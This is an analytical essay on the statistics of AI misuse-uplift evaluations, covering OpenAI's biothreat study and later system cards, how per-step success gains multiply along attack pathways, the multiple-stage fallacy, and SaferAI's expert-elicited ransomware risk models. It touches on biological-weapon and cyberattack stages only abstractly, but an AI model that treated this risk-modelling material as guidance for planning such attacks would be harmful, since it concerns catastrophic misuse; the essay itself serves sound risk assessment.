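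The evidence from the direction of the differences looks stronger when the students are included. A colleague of Marcus's noted that nine of the ten comparisons across the two groups favoured GPT-4, and expected an overall test to be "massively significant". If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, nine or more would favour it about 1% of the time. The students and experts were different people, so the two groups' results are independent of each other, but results on different tasks within a group are not. With a correlation of 0.3 between tasks, the chance rises to about 5%. That is some evidence of a real effect, but not massive evidence, and a test that used the sizes of the gains could give a stronger or weaker result.

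Marcus's most striking number comes from the formulation task, where 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8, compared with 1 of 25 without it. He describes this as experts being four times more likely to succeed, and says it was shocking that neither OpenAI nor the press mentioned it. But only five people reached that score. Even if GPT-4 made no difference, random assignment would put four or more of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from roughly 0.5 to 33. If one of the four had been in the other group, the ratio would have been 1.5 instead of 4.

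Marcus also singled out one task from a table of ten results because it looked large, and a claim chosen that way needs a correction for multiple tests under the rule that Hoffmann and colleagues propose. "Succeed" is too strong as well. OpenAI treats a score of 8 as a level for increased concern and says that, in principle, only a 10 means a step was executed successfully. On every task except ideation, very few people scored 9 or 10.

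Several of Marcus's other points are stronger. He objected that a non-significant result cannot prove that GPT-4 has no effect, particularly with only 25 people per arm. OpenAI had not claimed this, and interpreted the results as a sign that the research-only model "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". But the press coverage was less careful, and a reader of Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won’t Make a Bioweapon* could take the study to mean there was no danger. Marcus was also right that real attackers could work in teams and take more than five hours, so a score below 8 in the study is not very reassuring.

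He also complained that OpenAI didn't report its p-values or say which tests it used. The published appendix does say that OpenAI used t-tests and got the same result with a rank-based alternative. His complaint about the missing p-value for total accuracy is fair, because that value would show whether the result survives a mild correction. If the footnote refers to the experts, their average scores would need a standard deviation below about 1.2 points for their gain to pass the 0.005 threshold for a family of ten tests. OpenAI offered its data for download, so someone could check this, but a published reanalysis is hard to find.

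Marcus asked for a larger study of experts with a single preregistered test. Such a study would need about 55 experts in each arm for 80% power and nearly 100 for 95%, assuming that the total accuracy result was only just significant for experts and that the true gain equals the one observed. It may need to be larger still, since results that barely reach significance tend to overstate the true effect.

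### The case for OpenAI's analysis

OpenAI split the process into tasks partly to see how much GPT-4 helped at each stage, and a correction makes sense for that purpose. If GPT-4 had been useless, 50 tests at the 0.05 level would still have produced two or three significant results on average. If OpenAI had announced that GPT-4 helped with one particular stage based on an uncorrected p-value of 0.03, the charge of fishing that Marcus describes would have been fair.

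The study's intended use also supports a correction. OpenAI wanted a "tripwire", meaning a result that would prompt caution and further testing. If any one of 50 tests could trip it, harmless models would do so very often, so even Rubin would call for a correction here. Bonferroni is probably stricter than necessary, because accuracy and completeness scores for the same answer are likely to rise and fall together.

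None of this supports the headline claim of "at most a mild uplift", though, because that claim sets an upper limit on the overall gain, and separate tests with low power can't establish one. If the footnote refers to the experts and their result was only just significant, the 95% confidence interval for their average gain would run from about −0.2 to 1.9 points out of 10. A stronger result would narrow the interval, but OpenAI reported neither an interval nor an equivalence test against a gain it considered harmless. It could hardly have run an equivalence test, because it says nobody yet knows how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

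OpenAI could have reported the same data better by putting total accuracy in the main text with its p-value and confidence interval, labelling that analysis as unplanned if it was, and using the corrected tests only for claims about single stages. The conclusion would then have been that GPT-4 probably helped experts somewhat on average, but that the size of the gain was very uncertain and the data did not show at which stages it occurred.

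### Why the five results don't form a chain

Multiplying the shares of experts who reached the level of concern at each of the five stages would not show how many could complete a single weapon pathway, because OpenAI deliberately gave each task a different biological agent and process so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan for one weapon. If the share rose at every stage, the product would rise by much more, but it would combine results from unrelated tasks. Walsh's article conflicts with this account, as it describes the study as using a single threat scenario.

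The product of the five success rates would therefore be the chance of doing well on five unrelated exercises. To read it as the chance of completing a threat pathway, an evaluator would have to assume that GPT-4 helps as much with a given stage for one agent as for another, and the study has no data on that. The product would also leave out the physical work. OpenAI found that dangerous instructions were easier to find online than it had expected, and concluded that laboratory access and expertise were more likely to be the bottleneck. If so, a large gain in finding information might barely change the chance of completing the project.

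The steps within each task form a small chain, because the accuracy rule gives no credit for steps after a basic failure. The tasks themselves are not linked this way. The five scores can support a claim about the average gain in finding information, so total accuracy is a reasonable summary of them.

### What OpenAI reports now

OpenAI used the five-stage design again for a later model, GPT-4o. The *GPT-4o* system card (a safety report released with a model) describes experts and novices who worked with the internet, GPT-4o, or a research-only version of GPT-4o, and shows their pass rates in a chart.

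Recent system cards rely heavily on tests of the model by itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives each biology test its own "indicative threshold", often based on how well human experts did. Three of the tests cover practical laboratory knowledge. Because the model refuses some questions, the card also gives a score that counts refusals as successes.

| Test | Score | Refusals counted as successes | Threshold |
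| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48% | 63% | 36% |
| Open-ended protocol questions | 41% | 45% | 54% |

Astra passed one threshold outright, missed another, and passed the third only after the adjustment for refusals. The tacit knowledge test has 60 questions spanning all five stages of the 2024 study, but the card reports only one overall score. If the questions are evenly divided among the stages, a model could score 80% while getting every question about one stage wrong. Four other tests measure how well a model predicts biological results, and they address OpenAI's higher "Critical" capability level. Astra fell short of all four thresholds, which OpenAI calls preliminary. OpenAI set them partly on expert advice, and surveyed 14 outside experts for three of them.

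Comparing a score with a threshold avoids the argument about Bonferroni, but someone still has to combine the results. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for example, lists eight biology tests under a single heading for biological and chemical risk. The scores also no longer measure uplift directly, because a model that beats most experts on a quiz might not help a person who already has the internet.

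OpenAI has sometimes applied safeguards as a precaution. When it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as "High" capability in biology and chemistry and switched on the corresponding safeguards, while saying that it lacked definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. This approach fits OpenAI's 2024 remark about false negatives much better than a corrected significance test does.

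OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still groups its biology evaluations under the High and Critical levels, and OpenAI rated both models the card covers as High. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that scores fell slightly on the High-level tests and rose slightly on the Critical-level tests. He doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating but isn't sure.

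The same card includes an exploratory test that comes closer to a connected workflow. According to the description quoted by Turner (2026) in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, the model had to design an experiment on harmless organisms, run the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, in a simulation of what would be several weeks of laboratory work. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for how much uplift on this test would be concerning, and it reported much the same gap in 2024.

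## How does a small gain at every step change the chance of completing the whole?

When an actor must complete every step, the gains multiply. In the five-step example, AI raises the success rate by a factor of 1.2 at each step and the chance of finishing by a factor of about 2.5. The uncertainty also grows, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest loss to a nearly eightfold gain. The figure of 2.5 assumes that the steps are independent and that each person gets one attempt at each. Without those assumptions, the same success rates can produce an overall factor as low as 1.1.

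### The product rule

The chance that two events both happen equals the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Repeating this for five steps gives

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4),

where P(3 | 1, 2) is the chance of passing step three for somebody who has passed steps one and two. This holds whether or not the steps are independent, because each later factor describes only the people who got that far.

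To compare people with and without AI, write the product once for each group and divide. The overall risk ratio R is then

R = r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄ × r₅,

where each r is the risk ratio at one step among the people who reach it. If the steps are independent, the people who reach a step are no better at it than anybody else, and an evaluator can use the ordinary success rates. In the five-step example this gives 1.2⁵, or about 2.49.

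The same compounding matters for AI agents that carry out long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how many steps an agent can take before its chance of a flawless run falls below one half. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and the agent never corrects a mistake, the answer is ln(0.5)/ln(p), rounded up, which gives 69 steps when p is 99% and 139 when p is 99.5%. So a gain of half a percentage point, which a test of single steps could easily miss, doubles the length of task the agent can manage.

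### Multiplying the uncertainty

Each ratio of 1.2 in the five-step example is an estimate from 50 people. The easiest way to carry its uncertainty through the multiplication is to take logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. If the errors at different steps are independent, their variances add up too. With n people in each arm and success rates of p₁ with AI and p₀ without it, the variance of ln(r) at one step is approximately

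(1 − p₁)/(n × p₁) + (1 − p₀)/(n × p₀) = 0.4/15 + 0.5/12.5 ≈ 0.067.

Over five steps the log ratios add up to 0.91 and the variances to 0.33, which is a standard error of 0.58. The 95% interval for ln(R) therefore runs from −0.22 to 2.04. Converting back from logarithms gives:

| | Estimated ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One step | 1.20 | 0.72 to 1.99 |
| All five steps | 2.49 | 0.80 to 7.7 |

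Multiplying the ratios for the five steps increases both the estimate and its uncertainty. On the log scale, the estimate is five times as large as for a single step, but the standard error is only √5, or about 2.2, times as large. The combined result is therefore 1.58 standard errors from no effect, compared with 0.71 for a single step, which makes the product easier to detect than any one step. If the steps are independent, about 62 people in each arm would give 80% power for the summed log ratio, compared with about 300 for a single step.

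A distance of 1.58 standard errors corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.057, the same value Stouffer's method gave for these data. When every step has the same standard error, dividing the sum of the log ratios by its standard error is the same as adding the z-scores and dividing by √5. So an evaluator who multiplies the ratios and reports that AI makes success 2.5 times as likely has no more evidence than the combined test provided. If the AI gave no help and the success rate were 55% at every step, about 11% of such studies would still produce an estimated overall ratio above 2.

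The two tests differ when some steps are noisier than others. Stouffer's method weights every step equally, but a sum of log ratios gives the most weight to the step with the largest standard error. Suppose only one person in 25 passes the fifth step without AI and two in 25 pass it with AI. That one extra success raises the estimated overall ratio from 2.5 to 4.1 and widens the interval to 0.3 to 53. If nobody in the control arm passes, the ratio is infinite and the method fails. This is a problem because the steps that few people pass often decide whether a project succeeds.

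The interval also widens when the same people attempt every step. If their results at any two steps have a correlation of 0.3, the interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 13. This correlation also means that the product of the ordinary step ratios no longer equals the overall ratio.

### When the same people pass every step

If skill alone determines success, the best 50% of people might pass every step without AI and the best 60% with it, while everyone else fails every step. The success rates measured at each step would be 50% and 60%, as in the five-step example. But the chance of completing the whole pathway would also be 50% without AI and 60% with it, so the overall ratio would stay at 1.2.

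The product rule still works here. Somebody who has passed the first step is certain to pass the others, with or without AI, so the ratios among people who reach each step are 1.2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. It would be wrong to use the ordinary ratio of 1.2 five times.

Real projects probably fall in between. Suppose half of the participants are strong and pass each step 80% of the time, the other half are weak and pass 20% of the time, and AI raises both rates by ten percentage points. The average success rate at each step is again 50% without AI and 60% with it.

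| Who passes | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps independent | 3.1% | 7.8% | 2.49 | 4.7 |
| Half strong, half weak | 16.4% | 29.6% | 1.81 | 13.2 |
| Same people pass everything | 50% | 60% | 1.20 | 10.0 |

Dependence on skill lowers the ratio but raises the absolute chance of success and, in this example, the number of percentage points that AI adds. Assuming independence would therefore overstate how much AI multiplies the risk and understate how many people could complete the pathway. Whether the assumption is cautious or reckless depends on which quantity the decision uses.

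Without an assumption about how the steps depend on each other, their success rates put only loose limits on the chance of completing them all. If the success rate is 50% at each of five steps, the overall chance could be anywhere from zero (if everybody fails at least one step) to 50% (if the same people succeed at every step). If AI raises each rate to 60%, the range becomes zero to 60%. AI could even raise the success rate at every step and lower the chance of completing them all, if it spreads the successes over more people. An evaluator can check for this when the same people attempt every step, though 25 people per arm give only a rough estimate of how strongly the steps are related.

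For AI agents, success at one step can also depend on earlier steps, because one error can cause others. Sinha and colleagues gave language models the very simple task of looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total, and supplied the plan and all the necessary information. In their main experiment, most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best one had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors after 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the models' earlier output, accuracy on later turns fell as the share of planted errors rose. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this decline.

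Multiplying an agent's first-step accuracy across all the steps can make it look more reliable than it is. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can do better than the product suggests. For both reasons, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the product as only a baseline. It also cites evidence from 2,518 agent runs that agents seldom notice their own mistakes and often can't recover after the first one.

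### Bottlenecks and missing steps

Now suppose that AI raises the success rate from 50% to 60% at four steps, but the fifth has a 2% success rate with or without it. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the pathway rises from 0.13% to 0.26%. More than 99.7% of attempts still fail, although the overall ratio of 2.07 (1.2⁴) looks nearly as worrying as before. This doubling would make very little difference over a handful of attempts, but it could matter if thousands of people tried or if a single success would be catastrophic.

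AI could also do the most damage at the bottleneck. Perfect assistance can only double a 50% success rate, but it could multiply a 2% rate by 50. An AI system that raised the success rate at the bottleneck from 2% to 10% and changed nothing else would multiply the overall chance by five, much more than the four smaller gains achieve together.

Evaluators may not have measured the bottleneck. Hong and colleagues' trial with beginners left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some of the tasks. Each omission removes a factor from the product of the steps' success probabilities.

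Each necessary step can only lower the chance of finishing, so the chance of completing the measured steps is an upper limit on the chance of completing the pathway. The ratio for the measured steps, however, can be higher or lower than the ratio for the whole pathway. For example, the five-step pathway might omit a sixth step with a 10% success rate. If AI doesn't affect that step, the ratio stays at 2.49 while the chance of finishing with AI falls from 7.8% to 0.8%. If AI doubles the step's success rate, the true ratio is about 5, and if AI gives bad advice that halves the rate, the true ratio is about 1.2.

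### Second attempts and other routes

The five-step example allows one attempt at each step. Somebody working in private could often try again. If everyone gets five independent attempts, the chance of passing a given step at least once is

- without AI, 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 96.9%
- with AI, 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99.0%

The chance of completing all five steps is about 85% without AI and 95% with it, a ratio of 1.11. The gain per attempt has not changed, but people without AI now nearly always succeed at each step eventually.

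Attempts cost time and materials, however, and may attract attention, so an actor is likely to have a limited supply. Suppose the actor can divide a fixed number of attempts among the five steps, moving on after each success:

| Total attempts | Finish without AI | Finish with AI | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.1% | 7.8% | 2.49 |
| 7 | 23% | 42% | 1.85 |
| 10 | 62% | 83% | 1.34 |

The multiplied figure is therefore most relevant to an actor who can't recover from a mistake. Retries help only when failure is partly bad luck. Someone who misunderstands a step may keep failing in the same way unless the AI system explains what went wrong.

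Hong and colleagues gave participants unlimited attempts at each task during the eight-week trial, so their success rates already include retries. Raising those rates to a further power for repeated attempts would count the retries twice.

Alternative routes have a similar effect. If an actor can do each step in two independent ways, and each way works 50% of the time without AI and 60% with it, the success rate for the step is 75% without AI and 84% with it. Over five steps, AI then multiplies the chance of success by 1.76, compared with 2.49 when there is only one way to do each step. But if the alternatives are two separate five-step pathways, the chance that at least one succeeds is 6.2% without AI and 15% with it. The ratio is then 2.43, only slightly lower than for one pathway, and the chance of success, with or without AI, is almost double that for one pathway.

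An evaluator who tests only one method for a step can miss the effect of AI. If AI leaves the usual method's success rate at 50% but adds a second, independent method that also works half the time, trying both raises the success rate at that step to 75%, but a test of the usual method alone would find no improvement.

Adding the probabilities of separate routes overstates the chance that at least one succeeds, unless no two routes can both succeed. For example, if two independent routes each have a 60% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84%, not 120%. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that slightly overestimating each alternative in a long list can make almost any outcome seem likely.

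### Steps measured only on the people who reach them

Measuring each step only on the people who passed the earlier ones accounts for dependence between steps, so the product of those success rates is the right overall chance. However, the individual ratios then no longer show AI's effect at each step.

In a two-step example, half of the participants are strong and half are weak. Without AI, only the strong half passes step one, while with AI everybody does. AI has no effect on step two, where strong participants succeed 80% of the time and weak ones 20%. Among people who reach step two, the success rate is 80% without AI and 50% with it. AI appears to do harm only because it lets weaker participants reach step two.

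The overall chance rises from 40% to 50%, a ratio of 1.25. Multiplying the two ratios among people who reach each step gives the same answer, since 2 × 0.625 = 1.25. If the evaluators had let everybody attempt step two with fresh materials, they would have correctly found no effect there, but multiplying the ratios of 2 and 1 would have overstated the overall gain. An evaluation can give everybody fresh materials to learn where AI helps, and follow only the people who reach each step to learn how much it helps overall, but a single set of step ratios may not show both.

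Selection also makes later steps look easier than they are. In the half-strong, half-weak group from the table above, the success rate without AI among people who reach each step rises from 50% at the first step to 68%, 76%, 79% and 80% at the next four. The rate rises because the weak participants have mostly dropped out, not because anyone has improved.

The same issue has complicated the study of AI agents. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that agents fail at a roughly constant rate for each minute that a task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. In 2026 Ord concluded that the failure rate instead seems to fall as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that success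 rates across tasks of different lengths can't establish this, because the failure rate would also appear to fall if some tasks were harder than others. Extrapolating from short tasks to a long pathway is risky for the same reason.

### The planning figures of a laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues had to make these choices when they planned their trial, because they needed to know how many people to recruit. Their main outcome required the same person to complete three core tasks. Simulations based on pilot work gave them expected success rates for each task:

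| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First core task | 53% | 58% | 1.09 |
| Second core task | 58.5% | 85.5% | 1.46 |
| Third core task | 42% | 63% | 1.50 |
| All three, if independent | 13.0% | 31.2% | 2.40 |
| All three, as planned | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 |

The last row differs because the planners assumed a correlation of 0.40 between success at the first and third tasks. The chance of passing two correlated tasks, with success rates p and q and correlation ρ, is

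p × q + ρ × √[p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)].

For the internet arm, this is 0.223 + 0.099, or about 32%. Multiplying by 58.5% for the second task gives 18.8%. The same formula gives 39.4% for the AI arm, one percentage point below the published figure, perhaps because the planners used simulation.

A correlation between just two of the three tasks raised the expected completion rate in the internet arm by almost half. It lowered the ratio between the two arms' completion rates but widened the gap from 18 to 22 percentage points. Because a wider gap is easier to detect, the planners calculated that they needed about 75 people per arm for 90% power, rather than the 87 or so they would have needed if they had assumed the tasks were independent.

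The correlation may not have belonged in the calculation. Participants could start the third task only after succeeding at the first. If that meant meeting the full standard for success, no more than 58% of the AI arm could have passed the third task, so the planned 63% can't be a share of the whole arm, but it could be a share of those allowed to start. In that case it already reflects the dependence between the tasks, and plain multiplication would give the right answers of 13% and 31%. If the entry requirement was easier than the full standard, 63% could still be a share of the whole arm.

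Outside forecasters were less optimistic than the planners. In a companion study, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) expected 12% of participants to complete the sequence without AI and 27% with it, a ratio of 2.25. Both the planners' and the forecasters' estimates were far too high, since only 5% to 7% of participants in each arm finished. When the probabilities of separate steps are multiplied, a few errors in the same direction are enough to make the result badly wrong.

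### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to this way of estimating probabilities in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, where he criticises a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and multiplied these to get a 2% chance of winning. By the following March, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 74%.

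Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, identifies three errors. People don't update enough when they imagine the earlier stages have gone well, so their later probabilities are too low. They treat stages as necessary when there are ways around them. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. A wiki version of the argument, *multiple stage fallacy*, adds that the last of Silver's stages, a fight at the party convention, never happened because Trump already had enough delegates. Silver himself blamed his failure to base his early forecasts on a statistical model, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*.

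Yudkowsky recommends never reasoning this way. That seems too strong, and Jeff Kaufman, one of the people he criticised, made a good case against it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Kaufman replied that he had made each of his estimates conditional on all the earlier steps going well. He accepted that it is hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row and adjust fully. But he argued that thinking through the steps helps people avoid undue optimism, and that businesses get fairly good results when they multiply the probabilities of the steps to predict how many potential customers will buy. According to a comment quoted under Yudkowsky's post, top forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time.

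Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) multiplied six conditional probabilities to reach about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, an estimate he has since raised to more than 10%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares objected that anyone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. He also thought that if the first few surprising steps came true, some common cause would probably make the rest likely.

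Carlsmith answered that some outcomes do require many things to happen, and that describing them in fewer steps can hide this. His example was being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. Where a common cause links the steps, he would make it a separate part of the estimate. This is good advice for capability evaluations, where the obvious common cause is skill. The half-strong, half-weak calculation accounts for skill separately by computing the product for each group before averaging.

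Forecasters who call their estimates conditional may still judge each step as if it stood alone. Max Harms, an alignment researcher, made this point against a blogger who had multiplied five explicitly conditional estimates to reach a 2.6% chance of extinction from misaligned AI. Harms imagined somebody who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, because 99% feels reasonable for any one year. Together, those estimates imply a 63% chance of extinction within the century. Judging steps separately can therefore make extinction look too unlikely when the forecaster divides extinction into steps, or too likely when the forecaster divides survival into steps.

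Measured success rates avoid part of the problem, because a count of who passed isn't biased towards 50% as a cautious guess might be. But the combined result can still be wrong if steps are treated as independent or necessary when they are not. The objection applies more fully to models that rely on expert judgement. For example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses random simulation to combine estimated success probabilities for the steps of a cyberattack.

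For uplift, the bias can also run the other way. Experts who are reluctant to say that AI makes no difference might put the ratio at 1.2 for every step. Multiplied over ten steps, that becomes 6.2, and over twenty it becomes 38. Dividing the same work more finely shouldn't change the total. If AI raises the chance of success at a step from 50% to 60% and evaluators split that step into two equal parts, the chance for each part should rise from about 71% to 77%, a ratio of about 1.1. If an expert still says 1.2 for each part, the estimated uplift increases only because the list of steps is longer.

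## How have published risk models multiplied the steps?

Published models that multiply along a threat pathway mostly rely on expert judgement, since nobody seems to have measured a success rate for every step of a real attack. The most detailed is the December 2025 cyber report from SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray and colleagues estimate how much AI adds to the expected yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. They estimate that the AI systems of late 2025 increase expected damage in seven of the nine. The estimates vary so widely that the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

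### Building one of the models

Each of the nine scenarios combines an attacker, a target and a method. They range from an amateur who sends fraudulent emails to a state agency that steals defence secrets. Expected yearly damage is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. (A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the method in general form.) For ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, the baseline without AI is

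10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

An uplift study usually measures only the third factor, the success rate. If AI raised all four factors by a factor of 1.2, expected damage would roughly double, but the success rate would rise only from 6.4% to 7.7%.

The 6.4% is itself the product of the chances of success at each step. Murray and colleagues take their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", such as gaining first access or spreading through a network. They generally keep a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. In the ransomware model, two preparatory tactics always succeed, and nine others have best estimates between 50% and 90%, based on incident data, industry surveys and the researchers' own reasoning. Only about one attempt in sixteen succeeds at every tactic, even though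 none of them looks very hard for the attacker.

Sometimes an attacker can achieve a tactic in more than one way. For two independent techniques with success chances a and b, the model uses an "OR node", which gives

a + b − a × b.

This overstates the chance of success if the same defence stops both techniques. When the attacker has time for only one technique, the model uses a separate "choice" node.

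### Estimating the steps with AI

To account for AI, the researchers needed to know how each factor changes with capability. They defined capability by the hardest task an AI system can solve on one of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and asked cybersecurity experts what an attacker with such a system could do. Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed to take part.

This was a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. For each factor and each of five benchmark tasks, an expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. The ransomware model has ten factors to estimate, so each expert made 50 of these estimates per round. One expert seems to have ignored the baseline and gave a number that was a third of it.

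The researchers could not repeat the full process for the other eight scenarios, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates while playing five expert personas, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, where both kinds of estimate exist, the model's step probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. A 6% shortfall at each of five steps would cut the product by 27%. The model's figures for attackers, attempts and damage were up to 70% lower than the human ones, and the human experts' estimate of the overall increase in risk could be more than ten times the model's.

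*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for using language models in this way because they are cheap enough to produce thousands of estimates, and people can inspect and challenge their reasoning. Those are advantages, but the five personas come from one model, so they are not five independent experts. Murray and colleagues found less disagreement among the personas than among the humans, and readers could easily mistake this for greater certainty.

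A hacking puzzle may also be only loosely related to the attack step it stands for. For example, the model ties the chance that a victim pays the ransom to performance on Cybench, because that benchmark includes cryptography tasks. The researchers acknowledge that neither of the model's two benchmarks suits this factor.

The models combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing a random value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplying the values, and repeating this many times. Each run draws all its values from a single expert. This preserves the experts' disagreement about how competent attackers are in general, which affects every step. Suppose one expert thinks that attackers pass each of five steps 80% of the time, and another thinks 40%. Multiplying each expert's estimates separately gives overall success rates of 33% and 1%, which average 17%. Averaging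 the experts at each step first gives 60% per step and an overall rate of 7.8%.

### Is it enough to condition on the previous step?

The product rule requires each step's probability to be conditional on success at all earlier steps. Murray and colleagues ask only for the chance of success at a step given success at the previous one and a certain benchmark score. They justify this by pointing out that the whole attack fails if any step fails.

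The shortcut works if success at one step implies success at all the earlier ones, as when an attacker can't attempt step four without passing the first three. It also works if earlier results add no information once the latest result is known. But an attack can require every step without meeting either condition. An attacker might fail step two, succeed at step three, and still fail overall. This is a realistic concern because ATT&CK tactics don't always occur in a fixed order, and an attacker may use the same one several times.

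The half-strong, half-weak group from the previous section gives an idea of the possible error. If everybody attempts all five steps without AI, somebody who passes one step has a 68% chance of passing the next. The shortcut gives

0.5 × 0.68⁴ ≈ 10.7%,

while the true chance of passing all five is 16.4%. With AI, the shortcut gives 19.0% and the true figure is 29.6%. It therefore understates the chance of finishing by about a third, although the ratio hardly changes (1.78 instead of 1.81). In practice, experts probably imagine an attack that has got as far as the step in question, which is the right interpretation. It would be safer to ask them that explicitly.

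Conditioning every step on a benchmark score accounts for some of the dependence between steps, because a more capable AI system can help at several of them. It doesn't account for differences in skill between attackers in the same scenario, or for some victims being better defended at every step.

### What the models found

The table gives the most likely values for the five steps of the ransomware attack that the language model re-estimated. "Saturated" refers to a hypothetical AI system that can reliably do all the tasks in the benchmarks.

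| Step | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | Saturated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spread through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Final impact | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Product of the five | 10.9% | 17.8% | 22.6% |

With the AI of late 2025, no step improves by more than a factor of 1.22, but the five gains multiply to about 1.63. This resembles the five-step example, except that the inputs are judgements. The slight fall in the second row is probably noise, because a saturated system can by definition do everything the weaker one can, and the language model sometimes gave lower estimates for more capable systems.

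The full output is a very wide distribution. For the AI of late 2025, the simulated chance of a successful attack ranges from 0.4% at the 5th percentile to 15% at the 95th. Expected yearly damage ranges from $9 million to $1.7 billion, about a 200-fold difference.

The most likely value for the chance of success in the simulation is 1.6%, but multiplying the most likely values of all nine uncertain steps gives about 11%. When the ranges are wide and skewed, the most likely value of a product can be far below the product of the most likely values. An evaluator who multiplies best guesses may therefore get a very different answer from one who simulates the whole chain with the same inputs.

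Murray and colleagues compare means instead, which avoids this problem but makes the results sensitive to extreme estimates. In the human experts' distribution for total risk, the mean was above the 75th percentile.

Expected damage fell in two scenarios with the AI of late 2025: ransomware attacks on large companies, and espionage by a leading state. The language model's stated reason was that AI tools would create friction for these attackers. But its ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which can lower the mean even if the best guess stays the same. The two declines may therefore be partly artefacts of these ranges, which could also have reduced the increases in other scenarios.

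Two other assumptions push the estimates up. The models leave out new defences, and they assume attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, with no safeguards. Murray and colleagues think the results can still help with relative questions, such as which risks to prioritise. This seems reasonable for the ransomware scenario, which has human estimates to compare with, but less so for the other eight scenarios.

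### The steps that nobody re-estimated

To save effort, the researchers did not ask the experts about any step with a baseline probability of at least 85%. A step that already succeeds 85% of the time can become at most 1.18 times as likely to succeed, so it makes sense to concentrate on the harder steps.

The trouble is that these limits multiply too. Three steps at 85% could hide a gain of up to 1/0.85³, or about 1.63. The ransomware model has four steps above the cutoff or exactly on it, so the largest gain it could miss is

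1/(0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85) ≈ 1.71.

This is slightly more than the total gain from late-2025 AI across the five re-estimated steps. It would require AI to make all four steps certain to succeed, which is unlikely. If AI halved the failure rate at each step, the missing factor would be about 1.32.

The cutoff matters most for very capable systems, which these risk models should help people anticipate. An attack can't succeed more than 59% of the time when the four steps are fixed at their best estimates, even if the AI system never fails at the other five.

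Including the four steps would have added 20 estimates per expert to the 50 in each round. Asking about them only for the most capable AI system would add four estimates and show whether the rest were worth collecting. The cutoff has the same flaw as a rule that requires significance at every step.

### Who gets through the chain?

Sandberg and Nelson present an older and much simpler model, from biology, in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020). They ask whether the greater risk of a deliberate biological attack comes from the many actors with few resources or the few powerful ones. In their model, an actor has to pass N independent steps. The chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. Power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

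They find that a successful attack would probably come from a powerful actor, even though there are more weak ones. But weak actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of necessary steps falls. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on success.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 weak actors, who pass each step 30% of the time, and 10 strong ones, who pass each step 90% of the time. With five steps, the expected number of successes is 2.4 among the weak actors and 5.9 among the strong. With three steps, it is 27 among the weak and 7.3 among the strong.

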